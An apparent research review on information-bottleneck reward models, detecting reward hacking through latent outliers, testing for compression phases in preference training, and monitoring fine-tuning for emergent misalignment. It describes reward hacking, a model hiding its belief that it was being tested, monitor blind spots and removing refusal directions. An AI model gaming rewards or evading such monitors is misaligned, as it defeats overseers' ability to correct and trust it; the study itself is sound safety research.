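Developers commonly use the KL penalty in RLHF, so the last two columns are the more realistic comparison. InfoRM ran without that penalty here and still won easily on helpful prompts. On harmless prompts, which test how a model handles dangerous requests, it had only a small advantage with two of the models and lost more often than it won with the other two. Miao and colleagues attribute this weakness to some remaining reward hacking.

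RewardBench tests reward models directly, using comparisons in which one response is known to be better. InfoRM was more accurate on it for all four base models, by 1.2 to 3.8 percentage points. On held-out comparisons from Anthropic's data, the two kinds of reward model were about equally accurate, except that InfoRM scored 2.4 points higher on harmlessness comparisons with Llama 3.

Besides the penalty, InfoRM differs from an ordinary reward model in having a narrower representation, added noise and a different final network. The best evidence that the penalty itself matters comes from varying its strength, β. With Llama 2 on helpful prompts, signs of reward hacking appeared late in training when β was below 0.1 and disappeared when it was 0.1 or higher. Answer quality was best at 0.1. Miao and colleagues chose that value because a stronger penalty might also remove information about preferences.

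The 2025 version also gives a theoretical bound on generalisation error. The bound has no equivalent of the encoder term in Kawaguchi and colleagues' guarantee, so it doesn't account for memorisation, and the experiments support the method better than the bound does.

### Reward hacking as outliers

During PPO, the reward model stays fixed while the language model's responses change. Miao and colleagues passed these responses and the SFT model's responses through InfoRM and compared their latent vectors. GPT-4 labelled a response as hacked if it was severely repetitive, needlessly refused a request, or strayed far from the question. The hacked responses were far from the SFT responses in the latent space, while the other RLHF responses stayed close to the SFT responses. This happened with all four base models on 15 datasets.

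To measure how unusual a response is, they used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the SFT responses vary in each direction:

D = √[ (z − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − m) ]

Here m is the mean of the SFT responses' latent vectors, and C is the covariance matrix of those vectors, which measures how much each number in them varies and how the numbers vary together.

Suppose the latent vector has two numbers, which are uncorrelated and average zero over the SFT responses. The first has a standard deviation of 3 and the second of 0.5. Response A is at (3, 0) and response B is at (0, 3), so both are 3 units from the average. But A is one standard deviation away, which is ordinary, while B is six away, so their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 6.

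If the SFT vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, you can convert the distance into a probability. In two dimensions, the chance that an SFT response is at least a distance D away is exp(−D²/2). This is 61% for A and about 1 in 66 million for B. The detector flags a response if the probability is below 1%, which in this example means a distance of more than about 3. The Mahalanobis outlier probability is the share of responses that are flagged.

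When the language model was trained against an ordinary reward model, this share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Stopping training in response to the rise gave better answers than training to the end or using the standard KL penalty. Outliers were a useful sign of hacking only in InfoRM's latent space, because many outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation were not hacked responses.

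The detector may be less useful for subtler problems. GPT-4's criteria cover obvious faults such as repetition and needless refusal, so the results aren't evidence that the detector would also flag a persuasive but false answer. The probabilities are also inexact, because Miao and colleagues first transform the latent vectors to make hacked responses easier to separate and remove extreme samples so that the rest look more Gaussian. Removing extreme SFT responses makes the normal range look narrower, so the detector can flag more responses.

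The sharp rise in outliers isn't a compression phase either. The reward model's weights don't change during PPO, so the rise comes from the language model starting to write different responses. It doesn't show that the language model's representations hold less information. The change may also be more gradual than it looks, because the detector counts responses beyond a cut-off, as the misalignment tests did.

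Miao and colleagues then subtracted a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from the reward during PPO. This improved the results most on harmless prompts, where GPT-4 preferred the new version with Llama 2 to plain InfoRM in 39.2% of comparisons and preferred plain InfoRM in 16.3%. They also cite the low share of outliers as evidence that the method prevents reward hacking. But the language model was trained to avoid outliers, so a low share was to be expected whether or not its answers were better, and GPT-4's comparisons are more independent evidence.

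### A bottleneck can keep the wrong features

In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) object that compressing the whole representation can't guarantee the removal of any particular bias. To see why, consider the quantity that InfoRM tries to maximise before any approximation:

I(Y;Z) − βI(X;Z|Y)

The second term measures the information Z keeps about the responses beyond what the label provides. The formula favours features that predict the label while keeping little of this extra information, whether or not those features are good reasons to prefer a response.

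Suppose raters choose the longer response 80% of the time, and 2% of comparisons include exactly one unsafe response, which raters always reject. The table gives the value of storing each feature on its own when β is 0.2.

| Feature | Bits about the label | Other bits | Value at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which response is longer | 0.278 | 0.722 | +0.134 |
| Which response, if either, is unsafe | 0.020 | 0.141 | −0.008 |

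At the current β, length is worth storing but safety is not. Lowering β to 0.1 makes both worth storing, and raising it above about 0.39 makes neither worthwhile. No value of β would remove length and keep safety. The safety feature is perfectly reliable when it applies, but it applies too rarely to be worth storing unless β is low.

Miao and colleagues found that language models trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than those trained with an ordinary reward model. A bottleneck can therefore reduce length bias in practice, but the size of the reduction depends on the data and β.

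Li, Cheng and colleagues instead penalise information about biases that the developer has named. A second network predicts the bias, such as which response is longer, from the reward model's last hidden layer. The penalty compares how well this network's predictions fit the correct pair of responses with how well they fit other pairs in the same batch. If they fit the correct pair no better, the network has detected no information about the bias. In their tests, the penalty reduced biases related to length, formatting and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It also improved the language models' results on several benchmarks.

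This method gives developers more control over what the reward model discards. However, they can only penalise biases they know about, whereas a general bottleneck might also remove biases that nobody has thought of. The penalty also works poorly if the second network's predictions are inaccurate.

### Looking for features before and after the bottleneck

In *Compression at a Cost* (ICML 2026), Liu and Shukla examined which features remain after compression. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct a layer's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a concept people can recognise. In *SAFER* (2025), Li, Shi and colleagues had already used sparse autoencoders to interpret reward models.

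Liu and Shukla trained reward models on safety-oriented preference data with different values of β. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the representations immediately before and after the bottleneck. The spurious features they were tracking disappeared completely after the bottleneck, while features relevant to safety only weakened.

They also compared the models on RewardBench, where standard reward models had a higher average score than the best bottleneck model. Liu and Shukla conclude that compression produces specialised safety auditors that are worse at judging preferences in general. Their abstract omits the base models, the values of β and the scores, so we can't tell how large the difference was.

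A feature can be missing even when the information it represented remains. The autoencoder trained after the bottleneck may represent the same information with different features, or miss a feature that a probe could still detect. A weaker feature may also be just as easy to detect if the noise has shrunk with it, as in the first two rows of the table of penalties above. To show that information about safety was lost, researchers would need to test how well a new probe can recover it from noisy latent vectors.

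The labels researchers give features can also mislead. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained a sparse autoencoder on reasoning sorted into high-reward and low-reward groups. Its features separated the groups well, scoring 0.79 out of a perfect 1, while an autoencoder trained without the rewards scored 0.01. They concluded that their method had mostly found the form of the completions, not the quality of the reasoning. A feature that seems to represent safety might likewise respond to the typical wording of a refusal.

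### Do the two results conflict?

Both studies found that a bottleneck can reduce a reward model's reliance on spurious features. Miao and colleagues measured the length and quality of the answers that a language model wrote after training, while Liu and Shukla looked for features inside the reward model.

On RewardBench, InfoRM beat ordinary reward models with all four base models, while Liu and Shukla's standard models beat their best compressed one. The training data may explain the difference. Miao and colleagues used both helpful and harmless comparisons, so features that identify a helpful answer helped predict the labels. In data that is mostly about safety, many of those features would predict little, and a bottleneck would tend to remove them. The reward model would then do worse on general comparisons, which fits Liu and Shukla's description of a specialised safety auditor.

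It is less clear whether compression makes reward models worse at judging safety. InfoRM had weaker results on harmless prompts, but its accuracy on held-out harmless comparisons was at most 0.4 points below that of the ordinary reward models. Compression could also weaken features without affecting accuracy, as long as they remain strong enough to determine which response gets the higher score.

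To test whether the data explains the disagreement, researchers could train the same base model on safety comparisons alone and on a mixture of safety and helpfulness comparisons, with and without a bottleneck. They would need to use the same values of β for both datasets and report RewardBench scores separately for safety and general tasks. If the explanation is right, the bottleneck should lower the general scores much more when the model trains on safety comparisons alone than when it trains on the mixture.

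## How could one test for the two phases in a preference-training run?

Researchers would need to save many checkpoints from a single run to test whether ordinary preference training fits and then compresses. At each checkpoint, they would measure how much information the representations contain about raters' preferences and about the rest of the input. DPO is the easiest method to start with because it trains on the same text throughout.

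### What to use as X and Y

In the 2017 experiment, the network's output was a prediction of the label Y, so training had to carry information about Y to the last layer. In DPO, the label only determines which response the loss treats as preferred (w) and which as rejected (l). The model never has to output the label, and it processes the two responses separately. The implicit reward also depends on the starting model's probabilities, which the network being trained doesn't compute. DPO could therefore succeed without making the label any easier to read from the activations.

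The label is still the best choice for Y, because it is the only part of the data that records what raters wanted. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) treats preference as a variable that is 1 for a preferred response and 0 for a rejected one, and considers how much information a response gives about that variable once you know the prompt. Conklin and colleagues instead pooled the preferred responses to all prompts, and separately pooled the rejected ones. Differences between prompts can then outweigh the difference between a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt.

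The measurement should also use both responses. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and raters always choose the better of two random responses. A response of quality q then wins with probability q. On average, knowing q leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether the response won, so a single response carries only 0.28 bits about its label, while the pair carries the full 1 bit.

Researchers could run each response in a pair through the model after its prompt, record the activations at the last token, and subtract one of the two vectors, chosen at random, from the other. A probe then predicts from the difference which response raters preferred. As with InfoRM's loss, if the probe's average loss on new pairs is L bits, the representations carry at least 1 − L bits about the label.

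X is everything the model reads, meaning the prompt and one response. Measuring how much Z keeps about all of that is much harder.

### The 1-bit and 13.3-bit limits

A representation can carry at most 1 bit of information about a balanced preference label, and less if raters are inconsistent. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed about 73% of the time. If each independently picked the better response with the same probability, that probability was about 84%. Even a representation that always identified the better response would then carry only 0.36 bits about the label.

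A fitting phase might therefore appear as a rise of 0.1 bits or less. With 10,000 test pairs, the standard error of the estimate would be about 0.01 bits, so a rise of 0.05 bits would be detectable. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error would be about 0.03 bits, and the same rise could easily be noise.

A counting estimate of the information a layer carries about its input has an upper limit far below the layer's capacity. If a layer has 4,096 units and each could take only two values, the layer could hold up to 4,096 bits. With 10,000 texts, the estimate can't exceed log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, and doubling the number of texts raises that limit by only 1 bit.

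A better estimator wouldn't solve the problem, because McAllester's limit applies to every method that makes no assumptions about the data. *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas* (Chen, Ou and colleagues, 2025) notes that such methods need exponentially many samples. In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to estimate mutual information from small samples. It did much better than older methods, but their data had only 2 to 32 dimensions. Reducing a layer to its 32 strongest directions to fit this range would discard weaker ones that the model may rely on, as Pythia 1B did on science questions.

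It would be more practical to measure how much information the model retains about a few chosen details of the input than to measure the total. For example, researchers could add one of 16 ticket codes, chosen at random, to each prompt. The code carries 4 bits and never affects which response is better. Researchers could also vary a detail that does affect which response is better, such as which of four formats the user asks for. These quantities are small enough to estimate from 10,000 prompts, and the theory makes a different prediction for each.

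| Quantity | Most it can carry | Prediction if there are two phases |
|---|---|---|
| Which response raters preferred | 1 bit | Rises, then levels off |
| Ticket code (irrelevant) | 4 bits | Falls once preference information has levelled off |
| Requested format (relevant) | 2 bits | Stays roughly level |

The training prompts need ticket codes too. Otherwise nothing in training would teach the model that the codes don't matter.

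A milder form of the infinite-information problem applies here. A deterministic model will usually give different activations to prompts with different codes, so the true information stays at 4 bits. Training can still reduce how much of that information survives a stated amount of added noise and can be read by a probe. Researchers should refit the probes at every checkpoint and use a small neural network as well as a linear probe, in case the code has only changed form. They should also probe several tokens, because attention can move a detail from one token to another.

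### Matching the pairs

Preferred responses often differ from rejected ones in length and correctness. If raters chose the longer response in 8,000 of 10,000 pairs, a model that learned only to represent length would appear to have learned preferences.

To prevent this, researchers could keep the 2,000 test pairs in which the shorter response won and a random 2,000 of the others. Knowing which response is longer then wouldn't help predict the label. The length gaps should also be similar in both groups, or the probe could still exploit them. To control for correctness, researchers could keep only pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong.

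Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) give a good example of this kind of matching in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. To measure how much one exposure to a document changes a language model, they formed 7,814 pairs of documents of similar length and difficulty, judging difficulty by how well the starting model already predicted the text. They then chose by coin flip which document in each pair went into the training data. Preference pairs could similarly be matched on how probable each response is under the starting model.

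Matching on correctness can remove real preference information, because raters may prefer a response for being correct, so it helps to report results for the full set as well. If preference information rises in the full set but not in the matched one, the model has probably learned to represent length or correctness and little else that raters cared about.

### Fixed texts and fresh samples

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training text, so measurements on that text reflect both how the model represents text and which text it generates. Suppose a model starts with eight equally common answers to a prompt and ends with two. The entropy of the answers falls from 3 bits to 1. The estimated information that a layer carries about its input can also fall by 2 bits, even if every layer still represents any given text exactly as before.

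The target changes too. If half of the answers pass the check at the start of RLVR, the pass-or-fail label has 1 bit of entropy, but once 90% pass, it has only 0.47 bits. Information about the label, measured on fresh samples, can therefore fall while the model is getting better at the task.

Researchers need to collect a fixed set of texts before training and use it at every checkpoint. For DPO, the set should contain held-out preference pairs. For reinforcement learning, it should contain equal numbers of passing and failing answers from the starting model. Both sets should also include ordinary web pages, because fine-tuning can change how a model represents one kind of text without changing how it represents others.

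Fresh samples are still useful because they show which internal states the model reaches when people use it. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the patterns of activity behind repetition and sycophancy. SFT changed these patterns substantially, while reward-based training largely preserved them and changed how often each one occurred or how strongly it affected the model's output. If other behaviours work the same way, reinforcement learning would show little compression on fixed texts and a lot on fresh samples.

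Researchers can check this by running the starting model on the trained model's answers. If the starting model's representations of those answers look just as compressed, the answers have become more uniform, and the fall is not evidence of how training changed the representations.

### What would count as two phases

With many seeds, layers and estimators, someone will find a curve that rises and then falls. The definition therefore has to be fixed before anyone sees the results. Banaei and colleagues chose one main statistic in advance and labelled their other analyses exploratory. A similar rule for DPO might require all of the following:

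- Preference information on held-out, matched pairs rises by at least 0.05 bits and completes 90% of its rise in the first half of training.
- From that point on, information about the ticket code falls by at least 10%.
- Information about the requested format stays within 5% of its earlier level.
- These results hold at a layer chosen in advance in at least nine of ten runs with different seeds, and in most of the nearby layers.

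The exact thresholds are a matter of judgment. Requiring nine of ten runs to pass is fairly strict, because if each run had a 50% chance of passing by luck, nine or more would pass only about 1% of the time.

Nothnagel and Geiger's compression factor needs a small change, because it compares the final estimate with the highest one at any time. A better version starts from I_t, the estimate at the checkpoint where preference information levels off:

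late compression = (I_t − I_last) / I_t

Suppose information about the ticket code starts at 3.2 bits and ends at 2.4. The original factor is 25% no matter when the fall happened. The new factor is 25% if the whole fall came after preference information levelled off, and 0% if it all came before.

A shrinking learning rate could also make preference information level off, even if the model had more to learn. The Tülu models that Li and colleagues studied were trained with a learning rate that fell linearly, so some test runs should keep it constant. Some runs should also last at least ten epochs, because a normal run might end before compression began. If compression appeared only in those long runs, the theory would gain some support, but the finding would matter little for ordinary fine-tuning.

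*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows why ten seeds aren't excessive. It measured social stereotypes in ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds. The overall score on one benchmark varied by 3.94 percentage points, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44. Only 72 test items covered physical appearance, so some of that variation may be noise. Even so, an average over many details of the input could hide a detail that the model compresses in some runs but not in others.

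### Controls

The estimate can fall for several reasons other than preference learning. Each control in the table tests for one of these, except the last, which checks that the measurement works.

| Control | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| DPO on the same pairs with shuffled labels | Compression that DPO causes whatever the preferences are |
| Continued training on neutral text | Compression that was already under way in pretraining |
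| Random weight changes of the same size | Information loss that any disturbance of the weights would cause |
| Several noise levels and temperatures | Compression that appears at only one level of precision |
| Reversible rescaling of the starting activations | A fall in the estimate without any loss of information |
| A run with a built-in bottleneck | A measurement that misses real compression |

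The shuffled-label run uses a coin flip to choose which response in each training pair is labeled as preferred. It should otherwise match the real run, with the same starting checkpoint, pairs, order and seed. Banaei and colleagues' results show how misleading a measurement can be without such a comparison. Papers they inserted into training became 0.0232 nats per token more probable relative to their held-out partners. But papers from the same source that they never inserted also became more probable, by 0.0421 nats per token, because the model had trained on similar papers.

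In reinforcement learning, random rewards serve the same purpose as shuffled labels. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo 2 checkpoints with random rewards and reported the outcome for every seed.

The test needs the neutral-text control because OLMo2 7B's estimated information about the current token was already falling late in pretraining. If that fall continued during DPO, it would look like a new compression phase.

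Runs can also move away from the starting model at different speeds. DPO's changes can be very small. In OLMo 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, Qi and colleagues found that the singular values of the weight matrices before and after DPO had a cosine similarity of 1 to six decimal places. A control run that moved much further might seem to compress more for that reason alone, so researchers should compare runs at equal KL divergence from the starting model on the fixed texts, as well as after equal numbers of steps.

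Soft entropy can supplement the probes, since it covers all tokens in a text. For a layer of 4,096 units and 100 reference directions, Conklin and colleagues' formula gives a temperature of about 0.005. Repeating the measurement at 0.00125 and 0.02 would show whether the result depends on the temperature. The noise added before probing should vary by similar factors.

For the rescaling control, researchers would divide each unit's standard deviation at a later checkpoint by its standard deviation in the starting model, then multiply the unit's starting activations by that ratio. This is reversible, so it loses no information. If the mutual information estimate falls as much as it did in the real run, rescaling is enough to explain the fall. Gritsai and colleagues use the same principle to create test data by applying reversible transformations to simple distributions with known mutual information.

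The last control adds a noisy bottleneck like InfoRM's to one layer and strengthens its penalty halfway through training. Researchers then know roughly when information should fall and have an upper limit on how much remains. If the probes on that layer don't detect the fall, they can't be trusted to detect a subtler one in an ordinary run.

### How to interpret the results

If the runs with real labels met the rule and the control runs did not, that would strongly support the claim. Finding the same order of events in another model family and another preference dataset would show that it wasn't specific to one set-up.

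Several results would weaken the case for two phases. If the ticket code also faded with shuffled labels, DPO might compress representations without learning any preferences. If the code faded while preference information was still rising, the model would be learning and discarding information in a single phase, as Saxe and colleagues saw in their linear network. A fall that appeared only on fresh samples, or at only one temperature, would reflect the text or the estimator more than the representations.

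Preference information might also never rise because pretraining and SFT already supplied it. Researchers should therefore track how often the implicit reward ranks held-out pairs correctly. If that accuracy improved while preference information stayed flat, DPO would have changed how the model uses its representations, but the representations would not have gone through a fitting phase.

To refute the claim for a given model and dataset, the uncertainty must be small enough to rule out a fall of 10%, and the same probes must have detected the built-in bottleneck. Finding no significant fall isn't enough, a point Ravulapalli and Chadha make about the lack of a clear trend in probe accuracy across five public checkpoints from an Olmo 3 reinforcement learning run. A single refutation would show that preference training doesn't always have two phases, though it could still have them in other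 models.

### What open checkpoints allow

Some of this work needs no new training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public checkpoints from the end of each training stage for OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Tülu 3 8B. With these, researchers could test the probes, compare temperatures and see whether preference information changes more during SFT or DPO. None of these models was trained with ticket codes, so researchers would have to use details that already occur in prompts, such as names or spelling mistakes.

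Checkpoints from within a training stage are easier to find for reinforcement learning. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists six from the final stage of OLMo 2 7B, one every 60 steps up to step 360. Six checkpoints are enough to compare fixed texts with fresh samples, but probably too few to determine when a compression phase starts.

Researchers also need to check that their base model is the checkpoint from which post-training started. Yahia and colleagues found that, for OLMo 2 1B, this checkpoint differs from the main released base model. Researchers who used the main release as the starting point would attribute some of the differences between the two base models to fine-tuning.

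Li and colleagues had to rerun DPO to get intermediate checkpoints. Banaei and colleagues have since trained two versions of OLMo 2 1B through the official SFT, DPO and RLVR stages with identical data, order and seeds, and they plan to release the checkpoints. A DPO run on 250,000 pairs in batches of 128 takes only about 1,950 updates, so saving a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, as Banaei and colleagues did in an earlier training stage, would give just one before the end. Testing for the two phases requires many more, especially in the first hundred updates, when preference information may rise fastest.

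The test therefore requires new training runs. Ten runs each with real labels, shuffled labels and neutral text would make 30 runs of a model with a billion weights, plus a few more for the bottleneck and the constant learning rate.

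## Would tracking compression help or mislead people who monitor training?

Developers could use soft entropy or effective rank even if neither measures lost information, as long as the measure they use changes when something important happens in training. Conklin and colleagues suggest stopping pretraining once a model no longer gets closer to optimal compression, and choosing the checkpoint with the highest optimality ratio or the one with the most preference information. They leave testing these uses to future work.

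### The case for tracking compression

Both measures take little compute because the model only reads text, without writing answers, and nobody has to grade anything. Conklin and colleagues use 10,000 samples of at most 512 tokens, or about 5 million tokens per checkpoint. Suppose a DPO run has 250,000 pairs of responses, and each response averages 500 tokens including its prompt. The run then trains on 250 million tokens. Reading a token takes roughly a third as much compute as training on it, so one measurement would add less than 1% to the run's compute.

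Compression measures can also change when the loss looks normal, as effective rank does during pretraining. In fine-tuning, the loss can be a poor guide to safety. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on narrow datasets such as risky financial advice. A monitor that used only the training loss missed 47% of the checkpoints at which a model had become misaligned.

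Another advantage is that the measures don't depend on what the model writes. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team expects outputs and written reasoning to reveal fewer problems as models do more of their thinking internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is a good reason to examine activations, but not necessarily to measure compression.

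The best argument for a general measure such as effective rank is that developers can use it without knowing which problem to look for. A probe for sycophancy detects only sycophancy, whereas an odd change in effective rank might lead developers to a problem they hadn't thought of.

The proposed stopping rule already looks doubtful, though. After its first phase, OLMo2 1B drifted slowly away from the line of optimal compression, so the rule would have stopped training long before the end, even if the model was still learning useful things.

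The optimality ratio looks even less suitable for monitoring fine-tuning, because it barely correlated with instruction following across finished models. Preference information is more promising because it correlated somewhat with instruction following.

### What a single number can miss

Suppose 100 directions hold equal shares of a layer's variance, so its effective rank is 100. Fine-tuning then adds a new direction that holds 0.1% of the variance. The other directions now hold 0.999% each, and the effective rank becomes

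exp(−100 × 0.00999 ln 0.00999 − 0.001 ln 0.001) ≈ 100.3

Few developers would investigate a change that small, but the new direction could matter a lot. Suppose it is active on only one prompt in 1,000, where it makes the model reveal passwords. For the direction to account for 0.1% of the total variance, its activation on that prompt has to be about ten times the standard deviation of an ordinary direction. That is roughly the length of the rest of the activation vector, so a probe for this direction would detect it easily. If the test text contained no such prompt, the effective rank would not change.

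In real models, too, a few directions can carry a distinction that matters for safety. *Skin-Deep* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) studied 21 instruction-tuned models and found that harmful requests and harmless instructions separated along a few directions. Removing selected directions made the models refuse less. A model could therefore lose much of its ability to refuse with little change in its effective rank.

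Effective rank also gives the most weight to the strongest directions, but Li and colleagues removed these and found that a model may hardly need them.

Averages of behaviour have a similar weakness. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ markedly in which behaviours have changed, and a low overall rate can hide a large shift in one behaviour.

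### What a rise or fall leaves unexplained

If training removed one of the 100 equal directions, the effective rank would fall to 99 whether the model had stopped representing typing errors, a fact about chemistry, or the difference between a harmful request and a harmless one. Developers would welcome the first change and want to prevent the last. The distinction matters because Liu and Shukla found weakened safety features in compressed reward models.

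Damage to safety may not appear as contraction. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) ranked fine-tuning examples by how much they were likely to damage a model's safety, then compared models trained on the top 1,000 and the bottom 1,000. The study computed a transformation matrix from each layer's representations of harmful requests. In all three models, training on the more damaging data gave this matrix a higher effective rank, and the gap grew in deeper layers. The effective rank of this matrix is a different quantity from RankMe.

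A rise isn't a reliable warning either. Effective rank rose throughout SFT and DPO in Tülu 3.1, which was an ordinary training run.

### False alarms

The estimated effective rank also depends on how many texts developers use to measure it. If activations in the earlier layer with 100 equal directions follow a normal distribution, the estimate would be about 99.7 with 15,000 texts and about 99.3 with 7,500. Both fall below 100 because some directions vary more than others by chance. Halving the test set would therefore lower the estimate by about as much as the password direction raised it.

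Reversible rescaling of the activations can cause false alarms too, and so can a change in soft entropy's temperature. Soft entropy can also fall when training adds the same vector to every activation. In the earlier example, one token's vector points right and the other's points left. If both vectors have a length of 1 and training adds 5 to the second unit of each, both end up pointing almost straight up. At a temperature of 0.5, the estimated information falls from 0.69 bits to 0.02. A developer using soft entropy would see severe compression, although the tokens are exactly as far apart as before. Effective rank doesn't change, because it depends only on how the vectors vary around their average.

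This kind of shift is likely in practice because even harmless fine-tuning can move the average activation a long way. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on 1,000 prompts about extreme sports, paired with either dangerous or safe advice, and measured how far the average activation moved along seven directions related to alignment. In Llama and Qwen, the safe advice moved it 72% and 65% as far as the dangerous advice did. Yet the models trained on safe advice gave misaligned answers less than 0.5% of the time, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% for those trained on dangerous advice. A monitor that measured only the amount of change could easily have raised an alarm for both kinds of training.

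### Hit and false-alarm rates for more specific signals

The monitor that Nghiem and colleagues built uses the direction of the change as well as its size. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. The method then has four steps:

1. For each trait, give the starting model five system prompts that express the trait and five that contradict it, each with the same 30 questions. Subtract the average activation for the second group from the average for the first. The result, scaled to length 1, is the trait's direction.
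2. At each checkpoint, run 115 neutral prompts through the model and average the activations at the last token.
3. Calculate how far this average has moved along each of the seven directions since training began.
4. Use these seven numbers to predict the share of misaligned answers, and flag the checkpoint if the prediction is above 6%.

They fitted each model's predictor on runs with four datasets, then tested it on 468 checkpoints from runs with three other datasets. At 217 of these checkpoints, the measured share of misaligned answers was above 6%. The table compares their monitor with monitors based on other signals.

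| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along the seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Movement along a single "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the shift in the average activation | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Overall size of the weight update | 50.2% | 16.7% |

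Using seven numbers instead of one doesn't explain the monitor's success. The monitor missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints when Nghiem and colleagues replaced the traits with seven unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, and 43.9% when they used seven random directions.

The comparison did not include effective rank or soft entropy. But the results give little reason to expect either to do well, since signals that did not account for the meaning of the change missed far more of the dangerous checkpoints than the others. Effective rank also would not detect a shift shared by all prompts, and the best monitor relies on the average shift.

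Even that monitor gave little advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, its first alarm came before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four, so the median lead time was zero. It does use fewer resources than testing behaviour at every checkpoint. The peak in the gradient norm can come too early, well before behaviour changes.

A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms when dangerous checkpoints are rare. Nearly half the test checkpoints were dangerous. If only 1 in 100 were, the monitor would correctly flag about 98 of every 10,000 checkpoints and wrongly flag about 198. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because all five of the monitor's false alarms in the main test came from runs that later became dangerous. Either way, a flag justifies running behavioural tests but not abandoning the run.

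The monitor also needs recalibration when the training set-up changes. Nghiem and colleagues trained it on runs that used low-rank adapters, and it missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints in runs that updated all the weights. A version fitted on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, but refitting it on that model's own data reduced the misses to 16.4%. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and recalibration did not fix that. All these tests used supervised fine-tuning, and Nghiem and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for reinforcement learning.

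Other signals may appear before behavioural tests detect a problem. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), misalignment appeared in evaluations once the share of bad training data reached a threshold between 25% and 75%. A feature associated with a misaligned persona was already active at 5%. The feature can reveal a problem that the evaluations miss, but the comparison is between different mixtures of data, not successive moments in one run.

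*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) uses the weights instead of the activations. It finds the directions in which small weight changes most affect aligned behaviour, then measures how much of a fine-tuning update lies along them. When fine-tuning updated all the weights, this overlap score distinguished datasets that badly damaged safety from those that damaged it less.

Refusal can deteriorate quickly, so the timing of checkpoints matters too. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ten harmful examples, and the directions associated with refusal shifted steadily as the model became easier to attack. A developer who saved only a few checkpoints might see the shift and the increased vulnerability at the same time, whatever signal they tracked.

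### Probes, feature comparison and explanations in words

Probes are the most direct way to check a concern that developers can name in advance. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and Goodfire built probes to detect it in real time. A probe like this is much easier to interpret than a fall in effective rank, but it needs labelled examples and may need refitting as training changes the representations.

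Feature comparison is better suited to problems that developers haven't named. It identifies the features or neurons that changed most between the base model and the fine-tuned one. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested a version that compares individual neurons, using models with planted problems such as emergent misalignment and backdoors (behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off). The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

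Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer using such a method could mistake the change in behaviour for a loss of information. A compression measure wouldn't settle whether the knowledge was gone, because it doesn't show which facts a model has kept.

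Activation-to-text methods describe a model's internal state in ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of the language model being studied. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction.

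In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Neither soft entropy nor effective rank could identify such a belief. However, the method's training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, and an explanation could omit a detail that contributes little to the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods.

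According to Lindsey, Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns more broadly that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly.

### Decisions a compression measure could inform

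A compression measure could help developers decide which checkpoints to test first. They could track effective rank on a fixed set of texts and run probes and behavioural tests at checkpoints where it falls outside its usual range. But establishing that range takes many runs. If developers set the range from ten ordinary runs, an eleventh ordinary run has a 2 in 11 (18%) chance of falling outside it at any given checkpoint. They would need 99 ordinary runs to reduce that chance to 2%.

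Tracking compression could also help people who monitor training decide whether a model needs more testing after quantisation, which badly affected some of Kulkarni and colleagues' models with extremely low rank. It could also show whether a new dataset or loss function changes the geometry of representations, provided the texts and settings stay the same.

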